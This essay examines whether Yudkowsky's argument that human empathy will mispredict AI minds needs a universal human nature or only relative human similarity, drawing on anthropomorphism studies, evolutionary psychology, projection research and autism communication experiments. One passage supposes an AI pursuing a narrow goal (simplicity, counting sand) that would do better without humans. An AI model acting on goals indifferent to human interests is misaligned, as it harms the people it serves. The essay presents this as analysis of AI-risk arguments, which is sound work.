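# Does the Case That AI Will Be Alien Need a Universal Human Nature, or Only Relative Human Similarity?

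## Why would empathy fail to predict an artificial mind?

People often predict what others will feel, want and do by imagining themselves in the other person's position. According to an old argument about AI risk, this method works only because humans resemble one another, and it will mislead anyone who applies it to an advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. A draft was circulating by August 2006.

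The argument depends on a claim about how alike people are. Yudkowsky took a strong version from evolutionary psychology, that all normal humans share the same complex mental machinery. A weaker version would be that people differ from one another much less than an AI could differ from them. If the argument needs only the weaker claim, it can still hold if the stronger one is false.

### From empathy to error

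Yudkowsky starts from the conditions under which human minds evolved. Our ancestors had to anticipate the humans they competed and cooperated with, and every powerful intelligence they met was human. Each ancestor's own brain was a working model of such an intelligence. They could therefore rely on self-projection, which means predicting another mind by asking what one would think, feel or do in its place. For example, they could guess how a rival would take an insult by asking how they would take it themselves.

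Empathy lets us predict other people because we resemble them. Someone who gets angry at insults can usefully predict how other people who get angry at insults will behave, without a theory of what anger is or how a brain produces it. But an AI need not resemble us. A person who wonders "what would I do if I were this machine?" will get an answer just as quickly, and it will feel no different from a good one, so our intuitions about an AI can be badly wrong without seeming so.

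The resulting mistake is called anthropomorphism, which means expecting human properties in something that is not human, without separate evidence for them. A person who has tested a machine and found a human-like trait in it has not made this mistake. In a short article from the same period, Yudkowsky (2006) used the example of Norse storytellers, who explained lightning by an angry god long before anyone explained it by electromagnetism, although a mind capable of anger is far more complicated than Maxwell's equations. Thor looked like the simple hypothesis because the people who proposed him had the machinery of anger in their own heads and took it for granted.

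The chapter's main example comes from pulp science fiction magazines, whose covers used to show a monstrous alien, the "bug-eyed monster", carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The alien has a wholly different evolutionary history from ours, so there is no reason why it should desire human women. If it feels such desire at all, it more likely desires other giant bugs. Yudkowsky doubts that any illustrator reasoned that all minds must be wired alike. The illustrator probably never thought about the alien's mind, but saw attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, and so assumed the alien would respond to it. E. T. Jaynes, a probability theorist, called this kind of error the mind projection fallacy, which means mistaking a fact about one's own state of mind for a fact about the object.

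That makes the monster a slightly awkward example of self-projection, because the illustrator doesn't seem to have imagined anyone in another's place. But it does show why the error is hard to catch. A critic can challenge the premise "aliens are like us" once somebody states it. Here nobody did, and the illustrator may not even have noticed making a prediction about another mind.

Pointing out the problem does not always help either. Yudkowsky imagines an illustrator who replies that an alien that starts out liking hard exoskeletons will soon find human skin softer and nicer, and will re-engineer itself to prefer it. This reply still assumes a human preference, only one step earlier. An alien that likes exoskeletons has no motive to make itself like skin unless it already holds human views about which tastes are worth having. Such an assumption has more places to enter in a longer chain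 of reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example of this from AI research in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By their account, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that an AI whose only goal was to find simple explanations for its observations would value humans, because humans produce science and art, which both involve simplicity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such an AI could achieve its goal far better without us. It could build huge numbers of devices that each generate complicated output from a short hidden seed, and then reveal the seeds. This sounds hollow to a human, but an AI with only that goal would have no reason to avoid hollowness.

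Their remedy is also a kind of perspective-taking, since it is to ask how one would get as much of the goal as possible *if one cared about nothing else*. So they are arguing only against the habit of filling in whatever one does not know about another mind with human tastes and limits, not against imagination in general.

Yudkowsky wants predictions about AI to rest on knowledge of how the particular system works, and the chapter does not conclude that AIs are unpredictable. No general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it performs multiplication, but engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. The danger he sees is unfounded confidence. Builders who know they cannot yet make a friendly AI are in a much better position than builders who feel sure theirs will be friendly but cannot say why.

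### Do people anthropomorphize against their own beliefs?

All this assumes that people keep projecting even when they know better. As evidence, Yudkowsky cites *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, in which Barrett and Keil (1996) tested whether people following a story imagine the same God they say they believe in.

They asked their subjects, university students of many religions and none, to assume that God exists. On a questionnaire, 94.4% agreed that God can perform several mental activities at once, and nobody said that God is in one place at a time. The students also listened to eight taped stories of about a hundred words each. In one, a boy prays after catching his leg between rocks in a river. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but soon pushes a rock aside and frees him. After each story, the students heard a series of statements and had about two seconds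 to mark whether each had been part of it. Some were plain facts, such as that the boy was swimming alone. Others added a human limitation, such as that God had *just finished* answering another prayer when God helped the boy. No story contained these limitations, so the right answer to those statements was always no.

The students were right about the plain facts 86.2% of the time but about the God statements only 38.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They "remembered" a God who attends to one thing at a time and has to be near things to perceive them, although they had rejected those limits in their questionnaires.

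A separate group of 15 heard nearly the same stories, but about a supercomputer of the year 4093 named Uncomp. It consists of sensors and effectors that cover every square centimetre of the earth, has no central processor, never moves, and does many things in many places at once. Fourteen of the group made no mistakes on a quiz about this description. The group then scored 49.1% on the statements that gave Uncomp human limitations, against 81.5% on the plain facts, and some recalled Uncomp moving about. Yudkowsky considers the key result to be that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as human-like, though somewhat less so than God.

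The result is suggestive but weaker than the chapter makes it look. A score of 49.1% on yes-or-no questions is about what guessing would give, so some errors may reflect confusion about an elaborate machine the students had learned about minutes before. Barrett and Keil themselves thought the concept was probably too new and complicated for most of the students to apply, and that the students may have fallen back on a human-like picture because it was easier.

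Yudkowsky also leaves out Barrett and Keil's second study, which helps show whether the bias can be overcome. This time students had the printed stories in front of them and could take as long as they liked. Barrett and Keil scored accuracy on the critical statements as a share of each student's accuracy on the plain facts. The figure was 62% for stories about God. It was 56% when students were told to think of God as radically different from a human, no better than with no instruction. But it rose to 92% when the stories were about three invented beings with God-like powers and students could consult a written description of those powers. The general warning had no measurable effect, while specific information removed most of the error. This suggests that remembering that AI is strange won't be enough to think clearly about it, and it supports Yudkowsky's advice to study the design.

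Westh (2011) raises a further doubt in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, arguing that the stories themselves prompted readers to imagine a human-like God. In the river story, God soon helps the boy *though* God is answering a prayer elsewhere. That contrast makes sense only if God has a location and needs time to get from one place to another, so a competent reader infers both. In Barrett and Keil's third study, 12 of 13 students who retold stories in their own words added human limitations without any prompting from test questions. This does not settle the matter, because they were retelling the same stories.

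The critical statements concerned location, attention and the senses. None concerned what God or Uncomp wanted, while the illustrator's mistake was about what the monster wanted. The experiment makes it plausible that people make human assumptions without noticing, but it did not measure how readily they attribute human motives to a machine.

### Two reasons why projection should fail

Even if people do project, that alone doesn't explain why projection succeeds with other people and fails with AIs. Yudkowsky gives two reasons, on neighbouring pages, but does not say how much his argument depends on each.

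The phrase "psychic unity of humankind" is older than evolutionary psychology. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Psychic unity of mankind* defines it as the doctrine that all human beings share a similar mental makeup, and traces its place in anthropology to Adolf Bastian in the nineteenth century. Yudkowsky takes a stricter version from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A complex adaptation needs many genes to work together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so selection can assemble such an adaptation only from genes that nearly everyone already has. Complex mental machinery must therefore be universal in the species, and people can differ only in relatively simple ways. As confirmation, Yudkowsky points to joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, which he says people in every known culture experience and show with the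 same facial expressions.

The psychological unity of humans explains why self-projection works so well among them, and also why they forget they are using it. Nobody meeting a stranger asks whether the stranger can feel joy. In the film *The Matrix*, the artificial intelligence Agent Smith is cool and blank until, under stress, his face shows ordinary human disgust, and few viewers would wonder why a program has that expression.

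The other support is a map that Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine. It shows mind design space, the set of all possible minds, with similar minds close together. All humans fit inside a tiny circle in one corner, within a larger but still tiny circle that holds all biological life. The rest of the map holds all other possible minds. The term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any particular spot on the map. Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a human has with a petunia.

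The conclusion comes directly after the map: "It is this enormous space of possibilities which outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning." It rests on the size of the space, not on genes, shared emotions or facial expressions.

We can check this by removing each support in turn. Suppose Yudkowsky is wrong about unity, and some people lack whole pieces of mental machinery that others have. The human circle on the map of possible minds is then bigger, but if it is still tiny compared with the rest, a mind from a distant part of the map is as far beyond human empathy as before. Now suppose unity is true in every detail, but there is no map. Then nothing follows about AI, because we can't infer from all humans sharing one design whether machines will share it too.

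The bug-eyed monster example supports the same conclusion. The illustrator gave the alien an attraction to women, which even many humans do not feel. The cover is still absurd, because the alien differs from the illustrator far more than any of those people do.

In June 2008, shortly before the book came out, Yudkowsky devoted a separate blog post to each support, on consecutive days. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued for unity in its strongest form, claiming that the design of Einstein's brain must have been almost identical to a village idiot's. He allowed one exception, for differences between the sexes, where selection can pull in opposite directions, and ended with the thought that humans must all be "very nearly clones".

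The next day's post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, was about the map and includes an argument from arithmetic. Among minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits, a claim that *all* of them do something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that *at least one* does it has as many chances to be true. So it is best to avoid saying that all minds do a thing, or that none do. This argument would hold even if there were no human beings. It also doesn't depend on the petunia comparison. A commenter, Phil Goetz, made a fair objection to the biology behind that comparison. Humans and plants share some ancient molecular parts, but *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu share the word "the", and that hardly makes them similar works. Goetz still accepted that the space of possible minds is very large.

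The two supports were hard to separate, however. The map post explains that humans occupy only a dot because they reproduce sexually, so "we can't be too different from one another". That is a much weaker claim than that humans are nearly clones. Both versions still appeared in 2025, when *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, said first that a primate's brain "resembles" the brains around it and then that it is the same kind of brain on the same architecture.

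Z. M. Davis, an early commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, granted that all humans are virtually alike compared with the vast range of possible minds, but noted that the variation among people is still enormous from a human point of view. Davis was thinking of morality, but the point applies equally to empathy. Does the argument that empathy will fail for AI need people to be nearly identical, or does it only need their differences to be small compared with that range?

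## How does relative similarity differ from universal human nature?

The universality premise is that all normal humans share the same complex psychological machinery. The relative premise is the weaker claim that people differ much less from one another than from some other set of minds.

The universality premise is only about humans, so its truth doesn't depend on whether other minds are possible. The relative premise is a comparison, so it has no definite meaning until someone specifies which other minds it includes. They might be all possible minds, the minds people are likely to build, or the minds that exist today.

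### What the universality premise allows

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) defended the universality premise to personality psychologists, many of whom study how people differ. They had to explain how human nature could be the same everywhere when each person has a unique set of genes.

Tooby and Cosmides start from how much a machine can change and still work. A car engine runs just as well if the radiator hose is a different colour, and a little better or worse if one part varies slightly. A radical change to one part will stop it unless other parts change to fit. An engineer can redesign many parts together, but random mutation almost never produces a matching set of changes, and sexual reproduction would soon break up any set that did arise. They conclude that inherited differences between people are mostly differences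 of degree within one shared design.

They compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot spread to the others. In their view, much of our genetic variety exists because it protects us from parasites in this way, without changing the design we share.

Their psychological example is aggression. Suppose everyone has the same complex mechanism for regulating aggression, but genes affect how much provocation triggers it. Some people would then have a "shorter fuse" than others and would pass it on to their children, but the mechanism would still be universal. Stomachs also vary in size, shape and acidity but are still the same organ.

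Tooby and Cosmides allow for much larger differences too. They count the two sexes as different "morphs", which are alternative designs within one species. The castes of some social insects look and act almost like separate species, yet they do not depend on different sets of genes. A female ant, for example, becomes a worker or a queen depending on her diet. Tooby and Cosmides also distinguish a person's innate psychology from the psychology that develops in particular surroundings, and they claim universality only for the innate part.

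The universality premise puts no limit on how much people differ. Tooby and Cosmides say that whether there are distinct human types depends on how the variation is organised, not on its amount. The premise would be true even if people differed enormously in temper, provided this was only because one shared mechanism had different settings. It would be false if people came in two inherited kinds with different complex mechanisms, even if the two kinds behaved almost identically.

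### Why neither premise implies the other

Suppose engineers scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the goals that advanced AIs might have, Bostrom (2012) notes that such an AI might inherit the motives of the person it was copied from, but warns that the process could corrupt them. If the copying works and we compare humans only with these copies, the universality premise could still be true of humans, but the AIs would share the same machinery, and a copy of someone would resemble that person more than the neighbours do. Differences between humans would no longer be small compared with differences between humans and AIs, so the relative premise would be false, and self-projection would work about as well on these AIs as it does on people.

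The genetic argument for universality cannot rule this out, because it concerns how genes come together within a species. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a comment under *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* that the principle does not hold for human artifacts, since people can make many coordinated changes to a design at once. That removes one reason to expect an AI to be similar to us, but it doesn't give a reason to expect the AI to be very different, because designers who are free to depart from the human pattern are also free to copy it.

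The relative premise can also be true where universality is false. The ruff, a wading bird, has three inherited kinds of male, or morphs. Independents are highly aggressive and hold small courts on a shared display ground. Satellites, which have paler feathers, join them in courting females. Faeders look like females and do not display. According to *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion*, the difference comes from a flipped stretch of one chromosome, containing at most 125 genes. A flipped stretch rarely exchanges genes with its normal counterpart, so its genes tend to stay together. Tooby and Cosmides had described a single block of genes that never recombines as the obvious way to engineer a morph, but said that genetic systems do not work like that, and the ruff looks close to an exception.

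If humans were like ruffs, with three inherited kinds that fought and courted by different rules, the universality premise would be hard to defend. But two of those kinds, Independents and Faeders, both look for food, avoid predators and try to mate. They are much more like each other than either is like a program whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. If the comparison is with programs like that, the relative premise is true of ruffs and would be true of ruff-like humans.

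*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) applies the relative premise to all biological creatures, not only humans. It starts from the claim that their minds occupy a small corner of the space of minds that AI technology could create. One of its examples from outside that corner is a mind whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Nobody thinks that humans, octopuses and wasps share all their complex psychological machinery, so if the claim about biological minds is true, it must be true for some reason other than universality.

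The two premises still tend to appear together because universality can be a reason to think that humans lie close together, as it was in Yudkowsky's post about the map. The entry on mind design space at LessWrong (2009), the discussion site that now hosts his posts, argues similarly. It lists things one can safely assume about a stranger, such as ordinary emotions, ordinary senses and a language, and concludes that humans fill only a "tiny dot" in the space. But the entry claims only that a random human will very probably have these features. Some people are born deaf, for example, but humans still fill only a tiny part of the space. A strong statistical regularity among humans is enough for this argument, and it is much easier to defend than a claim about every normal member of the species.

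### Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill

Bostrom hardly relies on a universal human nature when he states the relative premise. He opens his paper by asking readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form "a small and fairly tight cluster". In that space, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Their personalities may seem vastly different to us because the "scale bar" in our intuitive judgment comes from the range of humans who actually exist.

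Bostrom goes on to quote Yudkowsky's bug-eyed monster, but he leaves out the argument for psychological unity that went with it, and he does not mention genes, sexual reproduction or lists of human universals here. He brings up evolution a little later for a different purpose, to say that an evolved alien would probably have some motives we would recognise, concerning things like food, temperature, injury or offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might even resent free-riders. An AI need not care about any of this for its own sake, and its only fundamental goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

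Bostrom expects an alien to resemble us in its motives more than an AI has to, even though the alien would presumably have inherited none of our complex adaptations. So in his view, minds can be similar because they faced similar problems, even if they inherited no adaptations in common.

He uses anatomy to support the claim that Arendt and Hill are close neighbours. If their brains lay side by side, he suggests, we might not be able to tell whose was whose. Under a microscope they would look even more alike, with the same cortical layers, types of neuron and neurotransmitters. In a footnote he concedes that differences that look small can be "functionally profound".

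This concession matters because Bostrom wants a conclusion about motives, and brain anatomy is a poor guide to them. In *Nothing to see here*, Chen and Canli (2022) reviewed research on whether brain structure varies with the "Big Five" personality traits (neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience). They found 70 studies of grey matter volume and fewer on cortical thickness and surface area. Many reported links, but the results often conflicted. When Chen and Canli pooled the grey matter studies that they could combine, they found no link that replicated.

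Small samples may explain part of that failure. Gao, Taschler and colleagues (2025), in *Association between neuroticism and brain-wide structural outcomes*, note that most of the 17 studies in the neuroticism analysis had fewer than 100 participants. Using brain scans from 36,901 people, they found links between neuroticism and 40 of the 1,747 brain measures they tested. In a sample that large, however, a correlation of only about 0.02 passes their statistical threshold, so a link can be real but almost useless for predicting anything about an individual.

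An anxious person and a calm one may therefore have brains that nobody could tell apart by eye. This partly supports Bostrom, since it suggests that the visible structure of human brains varies little with personality. But it also means that we can't infer that two people want similar things from how similar their brains look.

Research on voles shows how a difference like the one in Bostrom's footnote might work. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while male meadow voles are normally promiscuous. *Individual Differences in Social Behavior and Cortical Vasopressin Receptor* reports that prairie voles have many receptors for the hormone vasopressin in one of the brain's reward regions, and that males do not form pairs if researchers block the hormone there. When researchers used a virus to add receptors in the same region of male meadow voles, the animals began to form attachments. A comparison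 of neuron types and neurotransmitters, like the one Bostrom imagines, could easily miss this difference because it depends on where one receptor is plentiful. A similar explanation involving oxytocin, another hormone long linked to pairing, has held up less well. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes prairie voles that formed pairs without working oxytocin receptors.

Yudkowsky's use of anatomy has a similar weakness. To show how alike humans are, he pointed out that everyone has a prefrontal cortex, a cerebellum and an amygdala. The next day, a commenter on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* noted that cats have these parts too, and asked where they would go on the map of minds and whether he could have written about the psychological unity of the mammals instead. The list of parts does little to show why the dot on that map should cover only humans.

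Bostrom gives better evidence in the same passage by comparing motives directly. Arendt and Hill presumably both cared about food, warmth, injury and what other people thought of them. The sand-counter cares about these only as a means to counting sand. This comparison makes it plausible that the two humans are close in their motives as well as their anatomy, and it would even if their brains had looked quite different. But the sand-counter is only a possible mind, so we can't yet infer anything from the comparison about the AIs that people will actually build.

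### Differences that are both tiny and enormous

Z. M. Davis had called humans virtually alike within mind design space but enormously varied by human standards. Davis worried about a different use of human similarity, guessing that *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* was meant to prepare for a later argument that there is a more or less objective morality for humans. Davis objected that what all people have in common cannot settle their disagreements. It makes little sense to tell someone that her moral stance is contrary to human nature, because if it were, no human could hold it.

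Yudkowsky replied in one line that this was not the argument the post was a "dependency" for, meaning that he was not preparing to make it. He did not dispute that people vary enormously.

He did not need to dispute it to make the argument about empathy and AI. "Enormous" and "virtually alike" describe the same differences on two scales. Two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to eat animals may be very close together on a map that also includes the sand-counter, but that closeness does not resolve their disagreement. Similarly, learning that people differ more than one had thought does not show how far an AI would be from them. Evidence of human diversity can weaken the relative premise only if the diversity is large compared with that distance.

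### One trait in numbers

Suppose we can measure a single trait, such as how strongly a mind reacts to an insult, on a numerical scale. A person who relies only on self-projection predicts that the other mind will react exactly as they would. The error is the difference between their own reaction and the other mind's.

Suppose we choose a human predictor and a target mind at random and independently. The predictor's value is the human average plus a personal deviation, and the target's value is the average for its own group plus a deviation. If we subtract one from the other, square the result and take the average, the cross terms disappear because the deviations are independent and average zero. This leaves

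average squared error = human variance + target variance + (gap between the two averages)²

The square root of this is the root-mean-square error, the typical size of a mistake in the units of the trait. When the target is another human, the gap is zero and human variance counts twice, once for each person. The table gives results for invented values. "Spread" means standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and the spread among AIs is 1 in every row.

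| Human spread | Gap between human and AI averages | Error in predicting another human | Error in predicting an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

In the first row, self-projection produces an error about seven times as large for an AI as for another human. Doubling the human spread doubles people's error about one another but hardly changes their error about the AI, which is still more than three times as large. Human diversity alone removes the contrast only when the human spread is about as large as the gap between humans and the AI, as in the third row. In the last row, humans are as alike as in the first, but the contrast nearly vanishes because the AI is close to them.

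Variety among AIs can produce the same error as a gap between the human and AI averages. If AIs had the same average as humans but a spread of 10, the error would again be about 10. This fits Yudkowsky's point that the term "artificial intelligence" covers a range of possible minds.

The calculation also doesn't use the universality premise. Suppose half of all people inherited a mechanism for reacting to insults that put them exactly 1 above the human average, and the other half inherited a different mechanism that put them exactly 1 below. Human nature would not be universal in this respect, but the human spread would still be 1, so the errors would still be 1.4 for another human and 10.1 for an AI whose average was 10 away.

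Real prediction is more complicated. People correct for what they know about one another, so a friend of Hill's would not have had to guess his sense of humour from their own. An AI may also have nothing that corresponds to taking an insult, in which case it has no place on the scale. The gap of 10 is the most important number in the example, but it is invented, and we could not find the real figure by studying only humans.

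## How alike must people be to understand one another?

Psychologists have measured how much better self-projection works between some people than between others. Their experiments can help settle whether empathy between humans depends on a universal design or only on enough similarity in whatever one person is trying to predict about another. We cannot use them to determine how different an AI would be from humans.

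### When does assuming similarity help?

Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked graduate students to predict the attitudes of one of three targets: the average married American consumer, the average fellow student, or their own husband or wife. Most researchers at the time assumed that people rely too heavily on their own attitudes when they make such predictions. Hoch worked out how much weight the students should have given their own position, given what else they knew about the target, and found that 65% of them would have been more accurate if they had assumed *more* similarity.

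Of the students predicting the average consumer's attitudes, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses. Hoch also found that predictions correlated with the real attitudes at 0.51 for spouses and 0.08 for consumers. Spouses know a lot about each other, so similarity need not explain all of that gap. But people are bad at using such knowledge. Hoch's students had trouble finding other information about the people they were predicting and applying it consistently, so their own attitudes were often the best guide they had. *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences* reports that knowing someone well can reduce accuracy when people receive feedback about that person's attitudes.

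The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a person's own attitude is evidence about other people's, because each person is a sample of one from the population, much like a single chip from an urn that holds an unknown mixture of colours. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains his argument with a couple who disagree about Ingmar Bergman's films. She likes them and he doesn't, and she thinks they are more popular than he does. Psychologists had treated this pattern as irrational because at least one of the two estimates must be wrong, but Dawes replied that the two people have different evidence. If both start out thinking that every level of popularity is equally likely, then by Bayes's rule (the standard rule for updating on evidence) she should estimate that two thirds of people like Bergman, and he should estimate one third.

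People do not have to be very alike to use themselves as a guide to others. Krueger and Clement imagine that 70% of film-goers like actor A, 70% like actor B, and 70% dislike each of C and D, with each person's four tastes independent. Only 24% of people then agree with the majority about all four actors. Yet for 65% of people, their own likes and dislikes correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and the correlation is negative for only 8%. So most people in this population could learn something about the others from their own tastes.

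We can apply the same reasoning to a trait on a numerical scale, such as how strongly people react to an insult. Suppose someone has a rough guess about the human average, and that both their uncertainty about it and the variation among people follow bell curves. To predict a stranger, they should start from the guess and move part of the way towards their own reaction. The best fraction is

weight on oneself = (uncertainty about the average)² ÷ [(uncertainty about the average)² + human variance]

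where the uncertainty is a standard deviation. If the uncertainty is 3 and the human spread is 1, the fraction is 0.9. If the human spread is also 3, the fraction falls to 0.5, and at a spread of 9 it is only 0.1. Self-projection therefore gets less useful by degrees as people become more varied, and nothing special happens at the point where they stop sharing all their machinery. The fraction also shrinks as someone learns more about the group. A person who already knew the average exactly would gain nothing by asking how they themselves would react.

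The calculation does require the predictor to belong to the population in question. We can't use a chip from one urn to estimate the contents of another unless we have some reason to think the two mixtures are related. Hoch's consumers may be a mild human example of this problem, because graduate students are not a random sample of married Americans.

People don't follow the formula closely. Krueger and Clement had 122 students at Brown University agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality inventory, and later estimate what percentage of adults would agree with each one. For every statement, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. Dawes's argument allows for some such difference, so Krueger and Clement also compared the estimates with the true percentages. Students tended to overestimate agreement more for the statements they accepted,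 though the average correlation was a modest 0.16. Neither explaining the bias beforehand nor showing students the true percentage after each estimate reduced it. In another experiment, the bias persisted even when students knew that 20 randomly chosen people had all answered the same way. Barrett and Keil's general warning about imagining God as human had been just as ineffective.

Robbins and Krueger (2005), in *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, pooled earlier studies and found that people project more onto groups they belong to, expecting members to resemble them, while projection onto other groups is positive but small. This counts a little against Yudkowsky's worry, since it suggests that people don't automatically treat every other mind as a copy of their own. But people seem to respond to group labels as well as to real differences. Projection onto one's own group was stronger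 for groups that experimenters had formed in the laboratory than for real social categories, even though members of laboratory groups usually have little reason to expect to be especially alike.

### Autistic and non-autistic people

People in different social groups may still think in much the same way, so autism is a harder test of whether understanding requires similarity. Many researchers now think that much of autistic people's difficulty with social communication comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic styles, although the clinical definition of autism, which includes lifelong difficulties of this kind, suggests that autistic people should have trouble understanding even one another. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which non-autistic people struggled to read autistic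 people's facial expressions and mental states. Other studies found that autistic observers predicted autistic people's movements better than non-autistic people's, and that non-autistic observers showed the opposite pattern. If mismatch causes this much trouble, human empathy may depend on a rather close resemblance.

An earlier experiment by Crompton's group, a controlled version of the game of Telephone, seemed to confirm this. A researcher told a story to the first person in a chain, who retold it to the second, and so on through eight people. According to *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, which analysed video from the experiment, 72 adults took part, 24 each in autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains. That made only nine chains in all. The autistic chains preserved the story as well as the non-autistic ones, but the mixed chains lost details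 significantly faster.

Crompton and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, after a journal had accepted their hypotheses and methods. This time each chain had up to six people and passed along both a fictional story and a factual passage. Autistic chains again did not differ significantly from non-autistic ones in how much they passed on overall, although they lost details of the fictional story slightly faster. But the mixed chains now did about as well as the others. The results were more likely under a statistical model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage.

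The researchers also asked people how much rapport they had felt, on a scale up to 500. Those who told the story reported about 36 points less in mixed chains than in non-autistic chains. But they also reported about 33 points less in autistic chains than in non-autistic chains, so a mismatch between partners can't be the whole explanation.

In a second experiment, reported in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment within and between autistic and non-autistic* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025), people showed one another how to twist a 24-wedge puzzle into the shape of a dog. Mixed chains again performed no worse. The two experiments must have used largely the same people, because their samples match in sites, number of autistic participants and those participants' average age, so the second result is less independent of the first than it looks.

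The large study is much better evidence than the small one, and it takes away the clearest example of communication breaking down between the two groups. Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied participants may have differed in so many other ways that autism made little difference, or that some autistic participants worked hard to fit in. They also note that real conversation is less orderly than a retelling task. All participants spoke fluent English, and their average IQ was high, so the result may not extend to autistic people who do not speak or who have an intellectual disability.

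Retelling a story is also a different task from predicting what the storyteller feels. A listener needs the same language, a decent memory and some grasp of why people in stories do what they do, but doesn't need to share the storyteller's style of conversation. People may still read the faces and movements of their own kind better, as the small studies suggest. These findings suggest that two people can be similar enough for one sort of understanding but not for another, as we would expect if empathy depends on local similarity. They don't show whether autistic and non-autistic people have all their complex machinery in common, and nobody needed to know that to run the experiments.

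### Are people too diverse for psychic unity?

Critics of psychic unity usually start from differences in how people feel and think, without measuring how well anyone predicts them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post about psychological unity, for example, granted that the ability to feel pity is a complex adaptation, and that people in general therefore have it. But the amount varies dramatically from person to person, and the commenter thought psychopaths feel none. Psychic unity then lets us predict only that someone will feel some unknown amount of pity, or none.

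This objection works better against the usefulness of the universality premise than against its truth. Tooby and Cosmides expected people to differ in how easily a shared mechanism is triggered. Yudkowsky also made an exception for single mutations that disable a whole mechanism, and the premise covers only normal humans, so a psychopath whose capacity for pity is broken does not refute it. But a person deciding whether to rely on a stranger's pity needs to know how common pity is and how strong it tends to be, and neither follows from universality.

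Another early commenter suggested that human populations contain several personality types that selection maintains because each does well when it is rare. A cheat might prosper among trusting people but do badly among other cheats, so neither type eliminates the other. If psychopaths were such a type, with complex machinery of their own rather than a defect, they would be a counterexample to the premise of universality. But the commenter's main evidence was a single gene, DRD4, and Yudkowsky's argument allows people to differ in single genes.

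A third commenter questioned the genetic argument. The commenter thought that a gene B that is useful only alongside gene A could spread even if only 20% of the population had A, as long as B didn't harm people without A. Selection for B would be five times weaker than if everyone had A, but it might still be strong enough. This weakens the claim that complex machinery *must* be universal, though it doesn't show that any particular human machinery isn't universal.

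Fost (2014), in *Are there psychological species?*, argues for a more radical kind of diversity, in which people can differ in the structure of their reasoning as well as in their opinions. He opens with a letter in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the British fascist Oswald Mosley that their "emotional universes" were too distinct for anything fruitful to come of contact between them. To illustrate differences in reasoning, Fost uses a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that 1% of people have. Many people think that a patient who tests positive is 99% likely to be ill. But among 10,000 people, the test will be positive for 99 of the 100 who are ill and for 99 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so only half of those who test positive are ill. Some people reliably solve such problems and others reliably fail, which Fost takes as a sign that they have different reasoning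 processes.

Fost proposes a way to measure the distance between two minds. He assumes that we could write any psychological process as a program, encoded in a string of symbols, and then count how many symbols we would have to change to turn one program into another. By this measure "house" and "horse" are one step apart, even though their meanings are unrelated. The measure is weak for the same reason, since two processes that differ by only a few symbols may still behave differently, just as two brains that look the same under a microscope may not want the same things.

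Fost's evidence does little damage to the universality premise. He says that experience probably shapes most of the relevant brain circuits much more than genes do, and Tooby and Cosmides claimed universality only for innate psychology. People who fail the medical problem can also learn to solve it, as some readers may have just done by following the calculation above. Russell also seems to have understood Mosley well enough to know that he wanted nothing to do with him.

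### How much variation is a problem, and for what?

Kaj Sotala (2010) made the dispute more explicit two years after Yudkowsky's post. In *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, he challenged psychic unity, which he called the dominant belief on LessWrong. He was summarising *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending that makes contested claims about psychological differences between human populations. The logic of the dispute does not depend on whether those claims are true.

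By Sotala's account, Cochran and Harpending admit that humans have probably not had time to develop new complex adaptations in the past 50,000 years, but argue that minor changes can spread quickly and still have powerful effects. They cite a Russian breeding experiment that took only forty years to produce friendly foxes that enjoyed human contact. If people had changed only in this way, with the same machinery set to different levels, the universality premise would still be true. Their example of fish in dark caves is a bigger threat to the premise. The fish lose their sight within a few thousand years, because an adaptation that has become a burden can disappear much faster than it evolved. A human population that had lost a piece of mental machinery would be an exception to universality, even if nobody had gained any.

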